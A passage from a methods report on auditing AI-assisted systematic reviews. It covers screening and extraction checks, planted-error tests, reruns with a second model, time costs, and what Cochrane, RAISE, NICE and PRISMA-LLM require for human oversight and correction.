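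The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise a relevant study when they see one. The AI had rejected Lee and Kim's second missed study, and the human re-screeners at first rejected it too, because the trial had used glucose monitoring only as a secondary measure. Lee and Kim changed their minds after a closer look. If auditors miss 13% of relevant records, as single screeners did in the Cochrane Crowd trial, the bound after 300 clean records rises from 97 lost studies to about 110.

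When a sample of rejected records contains a relevant study, the reason it was rejected may be more useful than the percentage of records wrongly rejected. Lee and Kim could have checked every record that failed on the same criterion, but they didn't read any of the other 239 rejected records.

An audit will also be biased if the team keeps changing the prompt and drawing new samples until one comes out clean, meaning it contains no relevant records. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) explains that the more often a team tests, the more likely it is to stop on a lucky sample. If 1% of the rejected records are relevant, a sample of 300 will be clean 5% of the time. If the prompt changes achieve nothing and the team draws up to five samples, the chance that at least one is clean is 22%. Teams should set the number of attempts in advance and report them all.

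### Checks before pooling

The comparison with the Retraction Watch database comes early because it is cheap and can remove a trial entirely.

Mo and colleagues propose doing the integrity checks in stages. When a study first turns up, software checks for a retraction, a registration, duplicate publication and oddities in the text or images. At the full-text stage, it compares the registration with the article. Reviewers then apply a tool such as INSPECT-SR, mainly to the trials the software has flagged, and run detailed statistical checks only on those that still look doubtful. This saves time, but the software may never flag a well-made fake. INSPECT-SR's developers recommend assessing every eligible trial, and the 20 hours in the table are based on doing so.

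Besides checking the registry for switched outcomes, the auditor can compare the extracted numbers with any results posted there. The auditor can also search it for finished trials on the same question that have no published article.

Recalculation by code takes little time once somebody has written the program. It should compute each trial's effect again from the raw counts, pool the results with separate software, and compare every number in the manuscript with the output. A simple test works on any risk ratio with a confidence interval, because the interval is symmetrical on the log scale:

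estimate² ≈ lower limit × upper limit

Trial A in the five-trial example has a risk ratio of 0.74 (0.50 to 1.10). The square of the ratio and the product of its limits are both 0.55, so the result passes the check. If the extractor records the upper limit as 1.01, the product falls to 0.51 and the program reports a conflict. The check doesn't catch swapped arms, however. Swapping the arms of trial E changes its result from 1.05 (0.71 to 1.56) to 0.95 (0.64 to 1.41), and both versions pass.

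### The values that could change the conclusion

If a review contains 400 extracted values and one of them decides the conclusion, an auditor who checks 150 at random has a 37.5% chance of checking that one. It is better to first work out which values could change the conclusion, and check those.

For a fixed-effect meta-analysis, the calculation is simple:

change in pooled effect = (trial's weight / sum of weights) × error in the trial's effect

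Take the five-trial review with trial E's arms swapped. The published risk ratio is 0.82 (0.68 to 0.99), which is statistically significant. The auditor does not know that anything is wrong, so a program reverses each trial's sign in turn and pools the results again:

| Trial reversed | Pooled risk ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|
| none (as published) | 0.82 (0.68 to 0.99) |
| A | 0.94 (0.78 to 1.13) |
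| B | 0.90 (0.74 to 1.08) |
| C | 0.84 (0.70 to 1.02) |
| D | 0.92 (0.76 to 1.11) |
| E | 0.84 (0.69 to 1.01) |

Reversing any one of the five estimates removes the significance, so the auditor has to re-extract them all. A smaller error could also remove it. The upper confidence limit is only 0.014 below zero on the log scale, and trial A has 25 of the 107 units of weight, so an error of 0.06 in its log risk ratio, about the difference between a risk ratio of 0.74 and one of 0.79, would bring the limit to zero. The auditor also has to check the five standard errors, because they set the weights, which makes ten numbers in total.

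The person who re-extracts them should not see the AI's answers, to avoid the automation bias that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. They work from the protocol's definition of each result and the original PDF with its supplements, and a program then compares their numbers with the AI's. In this example, the comparison would reveal the swapped arms of trial E, and correcting them would return the pooled result to 0.84 (0.69 to 1.01).

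The program should also test other mistakes, such as a standard error entered as a standard deviation or a trial counted twice. It should use more than one definition of a changed conclusion, since a shift that alters the GRADE rating can matter even if the result stays statistically significant.

A team that cannot assess every trial for trustworthiness can use the same method to decide which to check first. With E's arms still swapped, the result stays significant when either trial C or trial E is left out, but not when any one of A, B or D is. Trials A, B and D therefore deserve a full assessment even if no software has flagged them.

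Influence calculations can miss important errors because they use the extracted numbers. A trial with a wrongly inflated standard error gets too little weight and looks unimportant, as happened with the hospital deaths from the SELECT2 trial. A missing result gets no weight. Xie and colleagues use a grid of studies and target results that shows which results are missing. An auditor can use a similar grid to check each "not reported" entry for the main outcomes against its source.

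A large meta-analysis with a clear result may have no single value that would change the conclusion if it were wrong. The greater danger is then an error that affects many trials at once, such as taking the wrong time point from every paper.

### Sampling the other values

Random sampling works well for finding frequent mistakes. If 2% of the values in a large table are wrong, a sample of 150 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰) of containing at least one of them. The auditor should draw the values from all the trials instead of checking a few papers completely, because errors tend to cluster, as MetaRigor's did.

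Checking a random sample would have been useful for Ren and colleagues' extraction tool, which left 21 errors unflagged among its 741 high-confidence entries. A random sample of 150 of those entries would have a 99% chance of including at least one of the errors, and would include about four on average. Eighteen of the errors were in subgroup results and three were in results for whole trials. There were also far more subgroup results, so this is only weak evidence that subgroup results are more prone to error.

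*What level of automation is “good enough”?* proposes three levels of automation, matched to how complex and risky each type of data is. An auditor can divide the sample in a similar way and check a larger share of the difficult items than of the easy ones. The overall error rate then has to be weighted by each group's share of the full table, or the extra difficult items will inflate it.

When auditors find an error in the sample, they should search for others of the same kind. If the model entered a standard error as a standard deviation for one trial, the auditor should check every standard deviation in the table.

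### Planted errors

When a checker finds no errors, there may have been none, or the checker may not have looked carefully. Planted errors can help distinguish the two. Before the check, someone changes a few values in the data table, keeps a list of the changes, and gives the altered table to the checkers. For screening, someone adds a few relevant records to the sample of rejected ones.

Suppose the checkers find 15 of 20 planted errors and 6 real ones. Their detection rate is 75%, so:

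real errors still hidden ≈ 6 × (1 − 0.75) / 0.75 = 2

With only 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from 51% to 91%, and the estimated number of hidden errors ranges from about 1 to 6. The estimate also assumes that the real errors are no harder to find than the planted ones. After the audit, a program has to restore the original values and confirm that no planted errors remain, or the audit will have added errors to the review.

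Human checkers have done badly on tests with planted errors. *Keep calm and carry on* describes an experiment in which researchers put nine major and five minor errors into three papers and sent the papers to more than 600 reviewers for the BMJ. On average, the reviewers found about three of the nine major errors.

*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review protocol* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the checker. The model compared a person's extraction table with ten sources on health and urban planning, judged the table accurate and suggested minor changes. The researchers then added 39 errors, including wrong dates and swapped columns and rows, and the model noticed 2. Its approval of the original table was therefore almost no evidence that the table was accurate. The model is old and had to check five documents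 at a time against open-ended text, so a current model asked about one number in one paper at a time would probably do much better. A team can test this by planting errors in its own table.

Newer models did far better in a different test. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested language models and two commercial review tools on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 found 71 errors, and the weakest tool found 30. Litvak deleted information as well as changing it, because models had quickly reached the top of the scale on an earlier, easier set of errors. The 7 errors that every system missed were all deletions. One of these deletions included a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures.

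An auditor of data extraction has an advantage over these systems because they can check the trial report for values missing from the table. The planted errors should therefore include some real values replaced with "not reported".

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about seven for each planted error it found. Many of the comments may have been correct, because the papers had flaws besides the planted ones, but a person would still have to read all 512.

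### A second model

In Litvak's test, running the same model three times found no additional errors. Combining the results of the different language models raised the number of errors found from 71 to 91, and adding the two commercial tools raised it to 93. An audit should therefore use a different model for the rerun, preferably from another company.

Running the same model twice mainly measures its consistency, as with meta-pipe's double screening. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI for analysing plaque in heart arteries, had Claude Opus 5.5 screen 3,634 records twice in separate sessions. The two passes agreed on 98.1% of records and cited the same rule for 92% of the records they both rejected.

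Rerunning a review with a different model can expose some of its errors. In Vivekanantha and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Pro was right or partly right on 10 of the 25 fields that GPT-5.2 got wrong, so comparing the two outputs would have flagged at least those 10. Gemini's run cost $1.25 and took 36 minutes for eight papers. That is good value, but it doesn't replace blind re-extraction of the decisive values.

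### After publication

Trials can lose credibility years after a review includes them. Mo and colleagues put the average time from publication to retraction at about 34 months. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, a trial that will eventually be retracted has a 70% chance of not having been retracted a year after publication. A clean retraction check is therefore weak evidence that a recent trial is reliable.

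A program can repeat the check every week at almost no cost and also look for corrections and newly posted registry results. Some authors in the e-mail trial lacked the resources for a new analysis. Software could help such authors by pooling the results again without the retracted trial and sending the old and new estimates to a named person. Mo and colleagues want databases to make retractions, expressions of concern and links to registrations easier for software to read, so that individual review teams don't have to do all the work themselves.

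If someone discovers that a model regularly confuses two columns, teams can find the affected reviews only if they recorded which model, prompt and PDF converter they used. The model's name may not be enough, because Litvak notes that providers update some models without changing the name. Litvak also notes that the two commercial tools gave no version, so only the run date could identify it.

### Whether checking cancels the time saved

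An obvious objection is that people who have to check everything might as well do the work themselves. Several groups have measured how long extraction takes when a person checks the AI's answers:

- Kasireddy, Chow and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, timed work on cancer trials. People alone took about 240 minutes per article, and the model with human verification took 64.5. The model alone took 4.5.
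- In the evaluation of a customised ChatGPT by Sercombe and colleagues, extraction and human review together took less than 14 minutes per study, 22 minutes less than human extraction. The model's own share was 27 seconds.
- *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* describes a pilot with two researchers. Extraction tasks in that pilot took 83 seconds each with AI and 114 without, and accuracy was 85% with AI and 80% without.
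- In *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, a randomised crossover trial, the averages were 27.5 minutes with AI and 34.5 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues ran the most realistic test, comparing methods inside ongoing reviews. The AI-assisted method saved a median of 41 minutes per study without a loss of accuracy. Checking therefore does not have to cancel the time saved, although it takes up nearly all the time that remains. In Kasireddy's study, checking took 60 of the 64.5 minutes.

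Some of this checking may have been superficial. Kasireddy and colleagues report 117,889 data points from 20 articles, or nearly 6,000 per article. To verify one article's data points in an hour, a person would have to check about 100 a minute. Unless most of the data points were empty or repeated cells, nobody can have compared each one with the paper.

In these tests the checkers could also see the AI's answers. Re-extracting everything blind would take Kasireddy's 240 minutes again and eliminate the time saved. Screening would also save no time if people re-read every rejected record, as an independent researcher did for *Optimizing prescription of resistance training for body composition, muscle strength*. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* reports that AI ranking cut screening time by 44%, but the participants only had to choose the ten most relevant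 of 100 records, which is much less work than making sure no relevant record is missed.

The objection therefore holds for full blind checking but not for a selective audit. The nine steps in the table add up to 49 hours. Van der Kuil and colleagues cite an estimate of 30 to 60 minutes per study for rating the risk of bias, so re-rating all ten trials would add another 5 to 10 hours. The total is about 5% of the 1,100 hours that a traditional review takes, but about a hundred times as long as AutoSynthesis needs to produce a report. About 20 of the hours go to retraction, registration and trustworthiness checks, which a review done entirely by people also needs.

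A team with only one day should probably skip the random samples. In about seven hours, it could trace the known studies, look up retractions, run the recalculation and re-extract the decisive values. These checks wouldn't estimate the overall error rate, but they would test the numbers on which the conclusion depends.

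## What review organisations, agencies and journals require

Under the main rules on AI in systematic reviews, authors are responsible for the result, should report what the AI did, and can mostly decide how to check it. The rules do not prescribe an audit like the one just described.

### The joint statement of November 2025

Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*, set out a common policy for Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (social policy), JBI (health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. It applies to people who write reviews for these four organisations:

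- Authors remain responsible for the review, including the decision to use AI.
- They may use AI if they can demonstrate that it does not compromise the review's rigour or integrity.
- They should report any AI that makes or suggests judgements.
- They should use AI with human oversight.

Judgements here include decisions about eligibility, risk of bias, extracted data and certainty ratings. Authors generally don't have to report using AI for help with spelling or grammar. For any other use, they must give the tool's name, version and date of use, justify using it, and describe any steps they took to verify its output.

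Cochrane has since made disclosure compulsory. According to Cochrane's *Author Digest, March 2026* (2026), the rule took effect on 5 January for reviews of interventions and on 4 May for all other types. Authors must also declare any financial or other interest in the AI tools they used.

Disclosure does not reveal errors. If a model swaps the arms of trial E in the five-trial example, the authors can name the model, cite a good evaluation of it, describe a spot check, and still publish a falsely significant result. Disclosure is more useful later, for tracing reviews affected by a model's known fault or seeing that two reviews used the same model. Both uses require authors to be candid. In a note on JAMA's August 2026 update to its rules for authors, the rheumatology news site RheumNow (2026) mentions that reported rates of disclosure are very low.

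The requirement to demonstrate rigour is more demanding. Authors should look for evaluations of the tool on topics similar to their own, and may have to pilot it in their own review. They should also consider who will use the review and how much error they can tolerate, but the statement gives no figures.

### RAISE

The joint statement builds on RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis), a set of recommendations by more than 30 authors, several of whom also wrote the statement. Thomas (2025) explains in *Responsible Use of AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE)* that people kept asking the founders which tool to use, and they found too little evidence to answer. The first version of the recommendations appeared in September 2024. Version 4 followed in early March 2026 (Cochrane, 2026).

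RAISE has three parts. RAISE 1 gives recommendations for each role, such as review author, methodologist or tool developer. RAISE 2 covers building and evaluating tools, and RAISE 3 covers choosing and using them.

RAISE 3 asks reviewers to examine a tool's purpose, training and test data, validation, usability, documentation and licence, and then decide whether to proceed, proceed with mitigations or not proceed. Cochrane's *Right tool, right job* lists reasons for not proceeding, including performance claims that come only from the developer. A strict reviewer could reject most end-to-end systems for that reason, since their developers ran most of the tests.

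The current recommendation for all tools based on language models is to proceed with mitigations. Thomas and Hair distinguish two kinds of mitigation in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*. Verification means checking that the outputs are correct, and applies to tasks such as translating a search from one database to another. Validation means testing whether the tool works well enough for the particular review, and applies to screening, data extraction and quality assessment.

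Verification would catch an invented subject heading if somebody looked up every heading. Validation can show that a tool often fails, but it provides little evidence about whether any single value is correct. If a tool passes validation but gets 2% of values wrong, there is still an 18% chance that at least one of the ten numbers behind the five-trial result is wrong, assuming the errors are independent.

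RAISE asks developers to follow open science practices, disclose their tools' limits and their own interests, and keep monitoring the tools. The joint statement calls for public information on how a tool works, its terms of use, the data and results of its training and testing, and its strengths, limits and biases.

Vendors who build on another company's language model may be unable to meet the requirements on training data. In *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, Flemyng and Lenkewitz acknowledge that reviewers know nothing about the data used to train such tools. They illustrate the danger with a medical student who scores 95% after seeing a leaked exam paper. A model may have the same advantage if its training data included the published review used to test it.

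Vendors can also interpret RAISE for themselves. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* explains how the company's tools are meant to align with RAISE, but adds that RAISE's authors have not endorsed the company.

RAISE may also influence American standards. The US National Academies are updating their standards for systematic reviews and scheduled a session on RAISE for 23 April 2026, according to their *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026). In their slides, Thomas and Hair propose that the new standards include the joint statement's four expectations.

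### What counts as human oversight

"Human oversight" could mean that a person makes every decision, checks every output, checks a sample, or only decides that the tool is good enough to use. The joint statement does not specify which, although the difference matters a great deal for silent errors.

Cochrane has since interpreted the expectation on oversight broadly, as essentially a conscious and justified decision to use AI. Authors who meet the other three expectations automatically meet this one. They still have to verify a language model's outputs or validate the model within the review. But if they choose validation, the rule doesn't clearly require anyone to look at outputs that weren't part of the test.

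In their slides, Flemyng and Lenkewitz give the example of a living review meant to inform national policy, in which an AI tool could make the decisions on titles and abstracts itself if its performance is acceptable, the system flags disagreements, and people can audit every decision. But they also say that AI should be "a companion, not a replacement".

### NICE and other agencies

Health technology assessment agencies advise on whether a health system should pay for a treatment, and companies often send them systematic reviews as evidence. NICE's *Use of AI in evidence generation* (2024) tells submitters to use AI only when it has demonstrable value. They have to declare its use, explain why they chose the method, and present the results of "careful technical and external validation". AI should augment human involvement, not replace it, with "a capable and informed human in the loop".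 The submitting organisation remains accountable for everything in the submission.

NICE considers data extraction by language models less well established than their use in searching and screening. But its statement sets no minimum accuracy for any of these tasks and doesn't specify how much of the output the human in the loop should check. A company could validate a tool on other papers, have an employee skim the results, and reasonably believe it had complied.

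NICE may eventually relax this position. *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE* (Sonabend-Friend, 2026) presents an aspiration for future agents to be "trusted to perform without human intervention", with end-to-end literature reviews as the example. The slides list in-house experiments, living systematic reviews and external consultations as the basis for updating the guidance.

The *Position Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) from Canada's Drug Agency adopts all of NICE's positions with small changes. In July 2026, the agency published further guidance on using AI to extract data from sources such as patient records, but it does not cover data extraction for systematic reviews. According to the law firm Smart & Biggar, the agency advises in this guidance that AI should not yet replace established methods that can produce reliable results.

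### PRISMA-LLM

PRISMA 2020 is the standard list of what a systematic review should report. It includes the use of automation tools, but in little detail. *PRISMA-LLM* (Zabaleta and Lin, 2026) proposes a fuller list for reviews that use AI.

They based it partly on 888 papers about automating reviews, published up to June 2025. Among papers from 2023 onward, 38.0% of those that used software products, such as Elicit or DistillerSR, reported no evaluation, rising to 44.4% when a software product was the only method. The figure was 9.3% for papers that used language models and 13.6% for those that used older machine-learning methods. Every paper on the more elaborate systems, which used retrieval, fine-tuning or agents, reported some evaluation.

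A vendor may have published an evaluation elsewhere, so these figures don't show that the products were untested. Zabaleta and Lin also point out that a paper on a complex system is often about the system itself, whereas a product may just be a means to an end. The annotation adds some uncertainty too. An older open model, Llama 3.3-70B, annotated the papers, and the researchers then reviewed the quotations it had collected. If the model overlooked an evaluation, they would have had no quotation to review and could have wrongly counted the paper as having no evaluation.

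PRISMA-LLM contains a checklist of 16 items and five levels of technical detail, from off-the-shelf software to systems with several agents. Several items would help a reader look for silent errors. Authors report which documents the system received, including supplements, and whether it truncated any. They report what proportion of the outputs somebody checked independently, and which errors they found. A reader could then see, for example, that the model never received the supplement containing a trial's secondary outcomes.

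The five levels describe complexity, not risk. An off-the-shelf product that rejects records on its own may need stricter validation than an elaborate system that only drafts text for people to check. Zabaleta and Lin therefore want stronger evaluation at any level whenever AI can change which studies or numbers enter a review. But they don't set a minimum share of outputs to check, and the checklist has no item on whether the checkers saw the AI's answers first.

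PRISMA-LLM is not an official PRISMA extension and has not been through formal consensus or user testing. A partial update of PRISMA 2020 to cover AI tools is under way, according to Cochrane (2026).

### Mandatory oversight or a known error rate

NICE justifies human involvement by the need to build trust in AI. More specific reasons are that one model can repeat the same misreading in many reviews, and that a good score on one topic may not carry over to another. Zabaleta and Lin also looked at 118 papers that were purely positive overall about language models. Of these, 52% still reported that the system fell short of the reliability or performance its task required. Those papers are at least a year and a half old, so the share may be lower for current models, but a useful tool may still need supervision.

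On the other side, Shi of Tulane University has argued that a documented process should suffice, since people already tolerate human error. Cochrane conceded part of this in 2025, writing that people assume humans are 100% accurate when they rarely are. The joint statement itself notes that a single person often screens the abstracts for a rapid review, despite a 13% risk of missing a relevant study. Nobody asks that person to validate their screening first, yet a model that misses 3% needs validation or verification. This difference is hard to defend on error rates alone.

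Requiring oversight also doesn't guarantee that it works, because people may defer to the AI, as many radiologists did in the mammogram experiment. A reviewer who approves everything the model produces meets the requirement but catches none of its errors.

However, the argument for a known error rate depends on knowing the rate for the review in question. This is practical for data extraction, where checking a random sample of 150 values takes about five hours. If the sample contains no major errors, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the extracted values have one.

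For screening, a team usually cannot measure a tool's error rate precisely enough within its own review. Showing that sensitivity is above 95% would require the tool to keep about 60 relevant studies without losing any, and most reviews include far fewer. The team then has to rely on tests from other reviews, where the tool may have performed better or worse. The case for replacing full human checking with a measured error rate is therefore stronger for extraction than for screening. Even for extraction, people have to check a sample of the outputs, so the practical disagreement is about whether they must check every one.

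### What the rules leave open

| Silent error | What the rules ask for | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or missing search term | a person verifies the translated search | how thoroughly to look for missing synonyms |
| Relevant study rejected in screening | validation within the review | the lowest acceptable sensitivity; how many rejected records to re-read |
| Real number in the wrong place | validation within the review | the acceptable error rate; the sample size; whether checkers work blind |
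| Same mistake by two models | disclosure of both models | whether the models have to come from different companies |
| Unpublished trial or switched outcome | nothing specific to AI | whether the system has to search registries |
| Fabricated trial that nobody has retracted | Cochrane encourages a trustworthiness assessment | whether authors have to do one |

Cochrane says there is no agreement on how well a tool must perform or how certain reviewers should be of that performance. CESAR's own limits vary between documents. For extraction, they are 92% and 97% on Cochrane's web page but 90% and 98% in the published protocol. The four organisations' joint AI Methods Group is still working on stopping criteria.

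A single limit may not suit every review, because an error rate that is harmless in a broad map of the literature could be dangerous in a review of a drug's fatal side effects. But reviewers who choose their own limit can do so after seeing the results. Cochrane advises setting it beforehand, and editors could enforce this by requiring a number in the protocol.

### Who corrects a published review

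Cochrane has the clearest procedure for correction, but it covers only retracted trials. Cochrane now checks the trials in its reviews against the Retraction Watch database. When it finds a retracted trial, it adds a note to the review and asks the review's authors to assess the effect on the findings. Editors then decide whether to retract the review. Cochrane encourages the authors to update the review whether or not it is retracted.

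Just under 1% of Cochrane's 9,500 reviews, or up to about 95, pooled retracted papers, according to Retraction Watch's *New system for flagging retracted papers finds scores of them*. Correction can be slow. In one of these reviews, on antioxidants for reduced fertility, a screening tool flagged four retracted papers in December 2023, and Cochrane added a note a year later. By March 2026, the note listed nine retracted or questionable studies that the review's authors would exclude "in the next update".

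Cochrane lets authors remove a retracted trial from a published review only as part of an update, because readers would otherwise think the search was current too. This is reasonable, but it makes correcting a review much more work.

Cochrane has set no threshold for how much of a review's data must come from a retracted study before the review is retracted too. When it developed the procedure, some people thought 15% was enough, while others wanted more than 50%. In the earlier example, the invented sixth trial has 19% of the weight and makes an inconclusive result look like a clear benefit. If weight is the measure, that review would be retracted under the 15% threshold but not the 50% one.

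The procedure starts with a retraction notice, so it would not detect a misread table in a review of sound trials. The joint statement makes authors accountable for such errors, but it sets no deadline for correcting them and doesn't specify who should do so if the authors have moved on. Its three demands on developers don't include warning past users when a fault is found. Since March 2026, Cochrane has allowed an entirely new team to update a review without writing a new protocol if the scope and methods stay much the same and the previous authors agree.
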